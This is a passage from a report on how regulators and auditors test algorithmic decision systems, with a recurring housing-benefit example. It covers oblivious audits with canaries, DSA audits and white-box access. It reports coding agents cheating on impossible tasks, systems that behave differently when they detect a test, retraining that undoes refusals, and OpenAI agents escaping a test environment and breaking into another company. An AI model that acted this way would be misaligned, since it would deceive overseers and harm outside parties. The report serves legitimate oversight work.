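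A more realistic test can also change the result. In Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues' *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an AI auditor looked for coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks. When the researchers gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, the average cheating score, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and agent and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum either way. Giving the auditor records of the agent's earlier work, with a summary of the test they came from, had the opposite effect and raised one score from 1.7 to 6.1. None of these scores is clearly the true one. A regulator that compares two products should at least fix the whole set-up beforehand and use it for both.

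Even a perfect imitation fails if it arrives through a channel that only the regulator uses.

### Secret cases and surprise timing

A secret test bank protects against tuning only if the vendor cannot keep the cases it has seen, and usually it can. Suppose the regulator holds 2,000 claims and draws 200 at random for each test. A vendor that saves them all will have seen about 41 per cent of the bank after five tests and 65 per cent after ten. Vendors that share the cases they have seen will reach those percentages sooner.

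The regulator therefore has to retire claims after use and write new ones, much as the Leapfrog Group updates its medication orders. The new claims should be as difficult as the old ones, or the regulator will learn little about the system from a change in the pass rate. The regulator can check the difficulty by mixing some unused old claims with the new ones. If the system does much better on claims it has processed before than on new ones of the same kind, the vendor has probably tuned it to the earlier claims. Changing only the names and amounts may not be enough, because a vendor can learn the pattern of a claim without storing every detail.

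An unannounced test prevents staff from preparing for it, provided that the regulator has already set up its access. With a few days' notice, the housing office could loosen its rejection threshold for a week or put its best caseworkers on duty. Surprise does not help against software that is always checking whether it is being tested. Volkswagen's software was in the cars every day, so a surprise visit to the laboratory would have found nothing.

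The regulator could also send its test claims slowly, for example four a week for a year. This makes a pattern harder to spot, but the vendor may update the system several times in that period. The regulator then has to record the date of each decision and may have too few claims to judge any one version.

### Comparison with real decisions

A regulator can use logs of past decisions to check whether a system behaves differently under test, without disguising the test cases. The regulator picks 300 claims that the office has already decided and resubmits them through the test channel. Suppose the log shows that the software originally recommended rejecting 40 of them, but it recommends rejecting only 12 in the test channel. Unless something else has changed, the system applies a looser standard to the regulator's claims.

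A difference between test and live results could have an innocent cause. The vendor may have released a new version, or the tax database may now hold different figures, so the regulator has to compare results produced by the same version from the same data. If the system uses a language model, its answers may also vary between runs, and the regulator needs to submit each claim several times to measure the variation.

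The method relies on an accurate log. A vendor willing to treat test claims differently might also edit its records or leave some out. The regulator can ask a sample of claimants for the letters they received and check them against the log, since the vendor cannot alter letters that claimants already have. The regulator should also copy the log before it says which claims it will resubmit.

### Proof that the tested version is the deployed one

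A digital fingerprint of the program alone misses settings stored elsewhere, which can greatly affect how an AI model behaves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra that the organisation, which tests AI models for biological risks, received before the model's release. All used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One early version, with some outside filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one set of harmful tasks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. Someone who knew only which model was tested could not have predicted any of these results.

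For such a model, the fingerprint also has to cover the instructions and filters around it. Cryptographers are working on stronger methods based on zero-knowledge proofs, which Godinot and colleagues describe. These let a vendor prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. One method certifies fairness on the data the system receives in actual use. The proofs require the vendor's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Secure hardware can also confirm which program is running, if the regulator trusts the chip's manufacturer.

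None of this shows that the system behaves the same way in and out of a test. The Volkswagens in the laboratory were the same cars that customers drove, but their software reduced emissions when it detected a test.

### Hiding the test from the vendor

In a proposal from August 2026, Godinot and colleagues let the vendor see a large collection of cases without learning which ones the regulator will use. They start from how little a vendor has to change if it knows the test. Suppose the regulator allows a gap of ε between two groups' approval rates, and the system's true gap on the test cases is d. To pass, the vendor must change at least

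(d − ε) × n

answers, where n is the number of test cases in the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, it can hide one percentage point by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

In the proposed "oblivious" audit, the vendor has to commit itself before the test:

1. The regulator and the vendor agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 claims.
2. The vendor runs its system on all of them, stores the decisions and sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of the stored set, so that it cannot change them later.
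3. The regulator secretly draws 400 claims at random and fetches those decisions by private information retrieval. With this encryption technique, the vendor's computer returns the right entries without learning which ones they are.
4. The regulator calculates the gap from the 400 decisions.

The regulator learns no more about the system than it would from an ordinary test of 400 claims, which should make the method easier for vendors to accept. But the vendor now has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. To bring the gap among all 2,000 claims down to the limit, it must change 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 answers. It would then still fail about half the time or more, because a random sample can easily show a larger gap than the full set. To pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the vendor to change

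(d − ε + √(2 ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n)) × N

answers, where N is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw.

More changes help the regulator only if it can catch some of them. It therefore includes a few verification cases, or "canaries", whose ordinary decisions it already knows, perhaps because it once submitted them through the public website. If the vendor changes a share s of all answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

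1 − (1 − q × s)ᵏ

Suppose the housing vendor changes 100 of the 2,000 decisions, so s is 5 per cent, and q is 0.8. The regulator then has a 56 per cent chance of catching the vendor with 20 canaries and an 87 per cent chance with 50.

Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances for models they had trained on three public datasets, assuming the vendor needed to hide half of its gap. The results below are for 50 canaries.

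| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

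The chance of detection often roughly doubled, but much of that increase comes from an assumption about the vendor. In the ordinary audit, the vendor removed half of its gap, just enough to pass. In the oblivious audit, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the vendor could not be sure of the 80 per cent chance of passing that the researchers had set as its target. They had it remove the whole gap, and the number of changed answers in all seven comparisons matches this. A vendor that accepted worse odds could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The social media example also shows that the method is weak when one group is small and the gap is slight.

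The encryption itself takes little time and data. Retrieval from a store of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions at one bit each, took roughly a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data. For a store of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 mebibytes. These timings exclude preparation, and the vendor also has to run its system on every candidate claim, not only on the 400 that count.

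The regulator needs the legal power to impose this procedure, and a candidate set that resembles real claims and includes enough people from the smaller group. It also needs good canaries, because the vendor knows all 2,000 candidate claims and could answer them all with a lenient version of the system that no claimant ever encounters. Only the canaries would reveal this, since their decisions came from the ordinary service.

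## Independent auditors and their limits

Someone has to write the verification cases, run the encrypted retrieval and maintain test accounts for weeks. If a regulator's staff can't do this, the regulator can appoint an auditor, rely on one the company pays, or use what researchers and journalists find on their own.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Incentives | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Whatever the law lets them demand | Varies widely between authorities | No fee from the company, but little time and possible political pressure | Low, if they stay within their powers |
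| Auditor that the company hires | Can be deep, on terms set in a contract | Can be high, though the company decides who is qualified | Wants the client to come back | Liability for leaks and for breaking professional rules |
| Auditor that the regulator appoints | Depends on whether the regulator can pass on its powers | The regulator can choose a specialist for each case | Wants the regulator to come back | Low for authorised work |
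| Researchers and journalists | Usually the same as any customer's | Often high, with less knowledge of the company | Free to criticise, but striking results get more attention | Closed accounts, lawsuits and possibly prosecution |

Skilled auditors are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than most public bodies could spend on such work. Auditing an ordinary benefits system takes less specialised knowledge, but New York City's enforcement department evidently had trouble even reading audit reports, since it missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found.

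Outside researchers may have the skills to audit a system but lack access to it. They could test Meta's ads and X's feeds because anyone can buy an ad or open an account. They have no similar way to test the software that scores housing claims, so independent research will tend to cover consumer platforms much better than government offices.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024 (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). Most had hired one of the "Big Four" accounting firms.

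*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these reports, three by the accounting firm EY on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and one by its competitor KPMG on TikTok. It covers three sets of rules that an auditor can hardly check without examining an algorithm, and records how the auditor in each report tested compliance with them.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
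|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Auditor checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Auditor could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Auditor reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a figure | Auditor accepted the age that users state | Auditor gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so how TikTok determines age went unexamined |
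| No ads targeted with sensitive data, such as health or politics | Auditor checked that advertisers could not select such data | Auditor noted that contracts made the advertiser responsible for its data | Auditor tested that the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

Only the YouTube auditor reported checking whether the options changed the recommendations, and it did not say by how much. None of the checks on advertising would detect a system that reaches people with a particular illness through interests that look harmless. The methods come from financial auditing, where an auditor confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the visit. That is reasonable for an approval procedure in an accounts department, but a recommender system keeps learning from its users, so its behavior can change after the visit.

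The conclusions are also hard to compare. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones on questions about as hard to verify. A reader could easily mistake KPMG's candor for evidence that TikTok is the worse platform.

Solarova and her co-authors saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They recommend adding tests with simulated users, a method Solarova also used in the TikTok experiment with teenage accounts. They would keep the existing audits, which cover matters such as security and staff procedures that test accounts cannot examine. The four reports end in June 2024, and later audits may be better.

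Holznagel, who read most of the first reports, found larger gaps. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding these conclusions, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. In its YouTube report, EY wrote of the platform's algorithms that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance". The other Big Four reports he cites contain similar disclaimers.

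One of Holznagel's examples concerns the rule that platforms must offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY's report did not mention the problem, though an auditor could have tested for it without special access by selecting the option on a phone and checking again later.

### Who chooses and pays

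A platform selects and pays its own auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to verify that a firm is independent and competent before hiring it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, warns of "audit capture", in which auditors cater to clients to keep lucrative contracts.

The rules partly protect against this. According to Tremau, a compliance consultancy, the main conditions are that the auditor may not sell the platform other services in the year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The Commission's regulation also bars the platform from influencing the auditor's methods and requires it to give the auditor access to its test environments. So the auditors were entitled to do much more testing than they reported.

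The auditor's criteria may matter more than the fee. Under the regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook's benchmark for "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final regulation dropped the suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own. Holznagel argues that an auditor who adopts the platform's reading of the law no longer assesses compliance with the law. A housing vendor allowed to set its own benchmarks could define a correct decision as one that agrees with its caseworkers.

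The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that give a company credit it has not earned. Its clearest example involves the outside assessments of privacy programmes that companies often have to commission after settling with the US Federal Trade Commission. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company with modest goals can do very well. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period it covered, including in cases about suspected breaches of wiretapping law.

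Paid auditors sometimes criticise their clients. X hired FTI Consulting, which examined X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust assessments. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, published in 2020, in which the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights".

Defenders of paid audits compare them to financial audits, which companies have long paid for and investors still rely on. But financial auditors work under common standards and can be sued or lose their licence. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress tightened these rules by restricting conflicts of interest and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. AI auditors have no equivalent body yet, so the comparison supports creating one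 more than it supports the audits published so far. Brundage and colleagues note that some financial auditors had become rubber stamps before the 2008 crisis, even with such a board in place.

One proposal would create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and no client would provide a large part of an audit firm's income. Ideally, under the proposal, companies would not pay their auditors directly. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by the regulator could pay instead, but the proposal leaves the choice open because there is little evidence on how well these options work.

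One of the few experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported the results in 2013. For a random group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the fee. A housing regulator could copy the whole arrangement fairly easily by charging each vendor a levy and drawing the auditor by lot.

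Under Illinois's law, the first in a US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, developers still pay their auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the developer may ban copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Much of the audit concerns whether the developer follows a safety framework that it wrote itself, so the developer may again be judged by its own standard. The law covers catastrophic risks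 and does not apply to ordinary software for benefits or hiring.

### What an auditor can learn from inside

Even an honest and well-paid auditor will miss problems if she sees too little of the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that inputs and outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A large AI model accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a separate filter blocks a harmful answer, she cannot tell how the model behaves when the filter fails. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer that knows the test can correct the outputs without correcting the reasoning.

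They recommend adding white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to related material, such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose a housing model turns a claim x with 500 numerical features into a score f(x), and an auditor wants to know which features would change the score most. From outside, she has to alter one feature at a time by a small amount h and submit the claim again:

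effect of feature i ≈ (f(x with feature i raised by h) − f(x)) ÷ h

Testing one claim this way takes 501 queries, and the method fails if the system returns only "approve" or "reject", because most small changes will not alter the decision. An auditor with access to the inside of a neural network can calculate all 500 effects exactly in a single pass. Attackers and auditors use these values, called gradients, to find the inputs most likely to make a system fail.

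An auditor can also look for information that a model should not be using. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. An auditor who can't see inside the chatbot can only collect conversations and check whether the answers differ. With internal access, she can train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program can't do better than chance, the chatbot probably has no basis for flattering either side. This evidence is weaker if the program is bad at reading the activity, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still developing.

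Another test that requires inside access is to retrain the model slightly. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who is allowed to retrain a copy can find out which abilities the refusals were hiding.

An auditor doesn't need most of these techniques for a simple scoring formula, and the surrounding material, such as a list of the system's objectives, is probably more useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes how, around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave an emotional "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it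 from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the list of objectives could have asked about the weights at the start.

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's computers without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, who already visit nuclear plants in person.

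### The case for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Training data, code and design documents cannot replace it because developers can build very different models from the same materials, and only the finished model shows how the system treats people. Black-box tests also expose fewer secrets, so a company has less reason to resist them, and a regulator can send the same cases to competing products however differently they work. The paper compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's internal numbers to inspecting each part as well.

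The Volkswagen case shows that a system can behave differently in such tests than in practice, so the paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match. To measure what people experience, a tester has to send cases through the ordinary service.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor specifies what she has to prove. In the paper's notation, an algorithm f complies with a rule if g(f) ≤ 0. One possible rule limits the worst error over a set S of cases:

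g(f) = (largest loss for any case x in S) − η

Suppose the loss is how many euros an award falls short, and the rule allows no shortfall, so η is zero. One underpaid claim proves a violation, and the auditor needs no inside access to find it. But 10,000 correct awards cannot prove compliance, because the largest error may be in a claim she did not submit. If the program is simple enough to read, she might be able to prove that no claim can produce a shortfall. Current methods rarely allow such a proof for a large neural network, even with full access.

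Companies also have a stake in this debate. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Google may have been right about some systems, but its position would also have let it keep its code private.

### Auditors inside AI companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which AI developers gave outsiders internal access. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test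 environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

Both visits concerned AI that the companies use internally, which no customer could have tested. Access was still incomplete. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

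The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to stay continuously and to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from these reports but not unfavourable findings. Until a law requires such arrangements, the company can end them. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on continued access may soften their criticism.

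Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much the auditor had to take on trust. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to run an audit at the third or fourth level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. EY's treatment of the provisions under investigation at Facebook shows why such a rule would help, since leaving a question open had few consequences for the platform.

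### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a platform without permission often have to break its terms of service, which may ban fake accounts and automated data collection. The company can respond by closing their accounts, as Facebook did in August 2021 to researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. The company can also sue for breach of contract, and defending even a weak lawsuit can cost a small research group more than the study did.

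Independent auditors also face risks under criminal law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer "without authorization", and researchers long feared that this included breaking a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination with fake profiles asked a federal court whether they could be prosecuted. The court found that merely breaching a site's terms would not be a crime under the Act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, but left open whether a limit on access must be technical or can be set by contract.

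The US Justice Department went further in 2022 and told prosecutors that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites do not by themselves justify charges under the Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes knowingly unauthorised access an offence, and as originally passed it contained no defence for research in the public interest.

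The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible data on the largest platforms. This helps researchers collect posts or ads, but it does not expressly allow them to pose as a 16-year-old. EY and KPMG skipped this provision, among others, in their audits of Facebook and TikTok.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established good practice. They point out that privileged access can defeat the purpose of some tests. A researcher testing whether a platform notices misuse has to look like an ordinary user, so permission to break the terms of service may help her more than a special account. She would need the company to promise not to sue her or close her accounts. They also want to avoid a situation in which nobody is liable for damage that a careless test causes.

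Testing a public benefits system without permission is even riskier, because a journalist who sends a housing office an invented claim is making a false statement to obtain money. A safe harbour for these tests could require her to register each claim with an independent body beforehand and return any payment immediately. Without that record, an investigator would have little evidence that her claim was a test rather than fraud.

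## What follows from a failed test

Suppose the housing office's system rejects a valid claim from the tenant with three part-time jobs. The office might reply that the tester typed the wrong rent, that the vendor has since replaced that version of the software, or that the rejection was a fluke. The regulator needs records to answer these objections, and it has to make most of those records during the test.

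### Recording and repeating the failure

For each test case, the regulator should keep the exact inputs (including any documents it uploaded), the full output, the time, the channel, and the system's version and settings. It also needs dated proof that it set the reference answer before it submitted the claim. It should keep the claims that the system decided correctly too, because the office can fairly ask how many claims the regulator tried before it found a wrong decision.

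The regulator can then resubmit the identical claim to check whether the system decides consistently, and submit new claims with other names, addresses and employers to check whether the failure affects more than one invented tenant. Suppose the office uses a language model that rejects the identical claim three times in ten. Those three rejections are still wrong, since the law entitles this tenant to support every time, but the fault may be instability rather than a consistent bias against people with several jobs. If the regulator alleges a difference between groups, it also has to rule out a false alarm.

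Next, the office and the vendor should have a chance to answer. France's equality body hears both sides whenever it uses its formal powers of investigation, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). A fair hearing requires the regulator to disclose the claims it relies on, and the office may find a mistake in one of them. Before disclosing these claims, the regulator should set aside some unused ones of the same kind so that it can later retest the system on claims the vendor has not seen.

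### Which legal duty the result bears on

A wrong decision on an invented claim deprives nobody of support. Whether it helps to prove a breach depends on which duty the regulator thinks the office or the vendor has broken:

| Possible breach | What the failed test contributes | What the regulator still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The office refused support to people entitled to it | The system rejects claims that meet every condition | That real tenants received such rejections |
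| The office discriminated against women | The system rejects slow claims more often than quick ones | That women submit more of the slow claims, and that the office has no adequate justification |
| The vendor did not manage a foreseeable risk | The system makes a harmful kind of error | That the vendor should have foreseen the error and did too little about it |
| The vendor's file is inaccurate | The system's results contradict the file | That the file describes the same version and the same kind of claim |

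A regulator needs much less evidence to open an investigation than to find a breach. A single wrongly rejected test case is a good reason to demand the log entries for every claimant with several employers, and those entries may help the regulator find real tenants whom the office turned away.

US discrimination law works in a similar order. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), a chapter on the timing of rules for algorithms, gives the example of an employer whose screening tool selects men more often than women. The disparity triggers the legal review, but the outcome depends mainly on whether the employer had a business justification, for instance that it designed the tool to predict job performance. To decide that, a court has to examine how the employer developed the tool.

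### When the company has to explain itself

Normally, whoever alleges a breach has to prove it. Under EU discrimination law, a complainant in a civil or administrative case only has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The accused company then has to prove that it did not discriminate. In a criminal case, the burden stays with the prosecution.

Shifting the burden of proof is especially useful against algorithms because the company usually holds the data that would explain the result. French law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that could put some people at a particular disadvantage. A tester therefore need not show that the company intended to discriminate or that its system used gender as an input. The Défenseur des droits accepts statistics and social science studies as evidence that can create a presumption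 of discrimination.

The housing regulator's matched pairs show that claims which take longer to check fare worse, but checking time is not a protected characteristic like sex or race. To show discrimination, the regulator would also need figures on how many women and men submit such claims.

### Facebook's job ads

Two equality bodies have applied these rules to Meta's delivery of job ads on Facebook. Both relied on tests by campaign groups, which used the same basic method as the academic ad-delivery experiments. Global Witness, a British research and campaign organisation, posted real job ads without targeting them by gender and recorded who saw them. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* reports some of the results behind the Dutch complaint, which Global Witness filed with a Dutch women's rights foundation.

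| Where the complaint or case arose | Ads shown mostly to women | Ads shown mostly to men |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Nursery nurse (95%), psychologist (77%) | Mechanic (96%), pilot (75%) |
| Netherlands | Receptionist (97%) | Mechanic (96%) |
| France | Job in early childhood care (94%) | Pilot (85%) |

The opposite skews are more convincing than any single percentage. If Facebook had more male users, or more men had been online that day, the ads for nursery nurses would have leaned towards men as well. The tests could not establish how much of the skew came from users' clicking habits and how much from competing advertisers, who may bid more to reach women. But once the burden had shifted, Meta had to offer an innocent explanation.

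The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, reports that Global Witness's research had created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it did. A company that never measures who sees its job ads will have little evidence to rebut such a presumption.

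MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta conceded its algorithm can include data on gender and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. It also quotes an earlier statement in which Meta said it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That does not rebut the test results, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone and Facebook's own delivery produced the skew.

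The French ruling followed on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) summarises it as a finding that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender. In its annual report, which does not name the platform but evidently describes the same case, the Défenseur des droits concludes more cautiously that the associations' results allow one to presume indirect discrimination. It also pointed to studies of discrimination by other algorithms, and recommended that the platform make its job ads non-discriminatory within three months. Meta rejected the ruling less than a month later.

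Neither body can force Meta to comply, because their rulings are not binding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the French body can order it to act by a set date and, if it still doesn't, publish a special report naming it. The French body can also submit its analysis to a court, which it decided to do in 120 cases in 2025. A job seeker who sued a platform could then present the test results with an official body's support, though the court would reach its own conclusion.

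The French body can also request an analysis itself instead of relying on outsiders' tests. After a tip from the data protection authority, it opened a case about a platform that pays people for small online tasks such as data entry, and asked a research team to analyse the platform's algorithms. The researchers found an opaque scoring system that could take points from workers and so reduce their income. The body identified a risk of indirect discrimination against economically vulnerable people. It also found discrimination in recruitment based on workers' nationality, place of residence and the location of their bank accounts.

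### Test purchases on Temu

In July 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had breached the Digital Services Act. The Commission relied partly on a mystery shopping exercise, which indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. A preliminary finding tells a company what the Commission suspects and lets it respond before any final decision. Temu said it would continue to cooperate.

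The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. The Commission alleged that Temu breached this duty by basing its assessment on general information about the industry instead of evidence from its own marketplace. The alleged breach was not the sale of any particular toy, but the purchases revealed a danger that a proper assessment should have covered. A housing regulator could use its test cases the same way against a vendor whose file describes the risk of wrongful rejections as negligible.

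About ten months later, in May 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million, as EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports. On 26 October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the problems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists the main commitments, including a risk analysis specific to Temu's marketplace, a check on whether its recommendations help illegal products spread, and "reliable metrics" for whether its countermeasures work. The two outlets differ on whether the four-month deadline covers the whole plan or only an interim assessment.

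The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November 2026, also criticises Temu's response to the risk, citing ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a tiny fraction of products and often does not check even those. It classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them in its physical checks, and it often failed to follow up on the results of spot checks. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Temu up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

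### Choosing a remedy

If the regulator knows what caused the failure, it can order the company to change that part of the system, for instance by removing the staff-time target from the housing system. Often a test from outside doesn't reveal the cause. The regulator can then specify the result it wants and let the company decide how to achieve it, as the French body did with job ads.

If the regulator orders the housing office only to close the gap between quick and slow claims, the vendor could comply by rejecting more of the quick ones. Meta's Variance Reduction System worked partly this way, sometimes reducing the number of people in both groups who saw an ad. A better order would set a minimum approval rate for valid claims of each kind, and a maximum for invalid ones so that the vendor could not comply by approving everybody.

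Correcting the software also does not help tenants it has already rejected. The office would have to search its log for claims from tenants with several employers or uneven pay, have caseworkers decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation, and pay what it owes. Until the vendor fixes the software, caseworkers could decide new claims of this kind without seeing its recommendation either.

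### Retesting with old and new claims

After the vendor changes the system, the regulator should test it on the claims that exposed the fault and on new claims of the same kind.

| Old claims | New claims | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The vendor has repaired the fault, at least for this kind of claim |
| Correct | Wrong | The vendor has fixed only the claims it has seen |
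| Wrong | Correct | The new claims are easier, or the repair is partial |
| Wrong | Wrong | The fault remains |

The number of new claims depends on what the regulator wants to show. In the earlier example, the system rejected only the slow claim in 12 per cent of the matched pairs. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing no such result in 24 new pairs would be

(1 − 0.12)²⁴ ≈ 0.047

A run of 24 new pairs without a failure, written in the same way as the originals, is good evidence of an improvement but weak evidence of a full repair. A system that still rejected only the slow claim in 5 per cent of pairs would have a 29 per cent chance of passing. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the regulator needs 299 new pairs without a failure.

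Running the old claims again after every update takes little effort and shows whether the repaired system has started wrongly rejecting them again. But they cannot reveal a new fault. A vendor might retrain the system to handle several employers and accidentally make it worse at reading handwritten payslips, so the new set should also include claims that are less like the original ones.

### Checking before use or afterwards

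Gillis and colleagues ask whether a regulator should check an algorithm before the company trains it, after training but before use, or once it is in use. They separate this from the question of which stage a rule governs. For example, a rule about training data applies before the company builds the system, but an authority might not check compliance until years later, after someone has complained. Article 79 of the AI Act allows such late checks.

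The stage between training and use is particularly valuable because a company can run a finished algorithm on test cases before it affects anyone. Human decisions usually can't be tested this way, since nobody can write down in advance exactly how a caseworker will judge every claim. Gillis and colleagues describe such tests as examining rows of data, meaning individual cases, whereas the targeted descriptions in Blattner's economic model focus on columns, meaning variables such as income.

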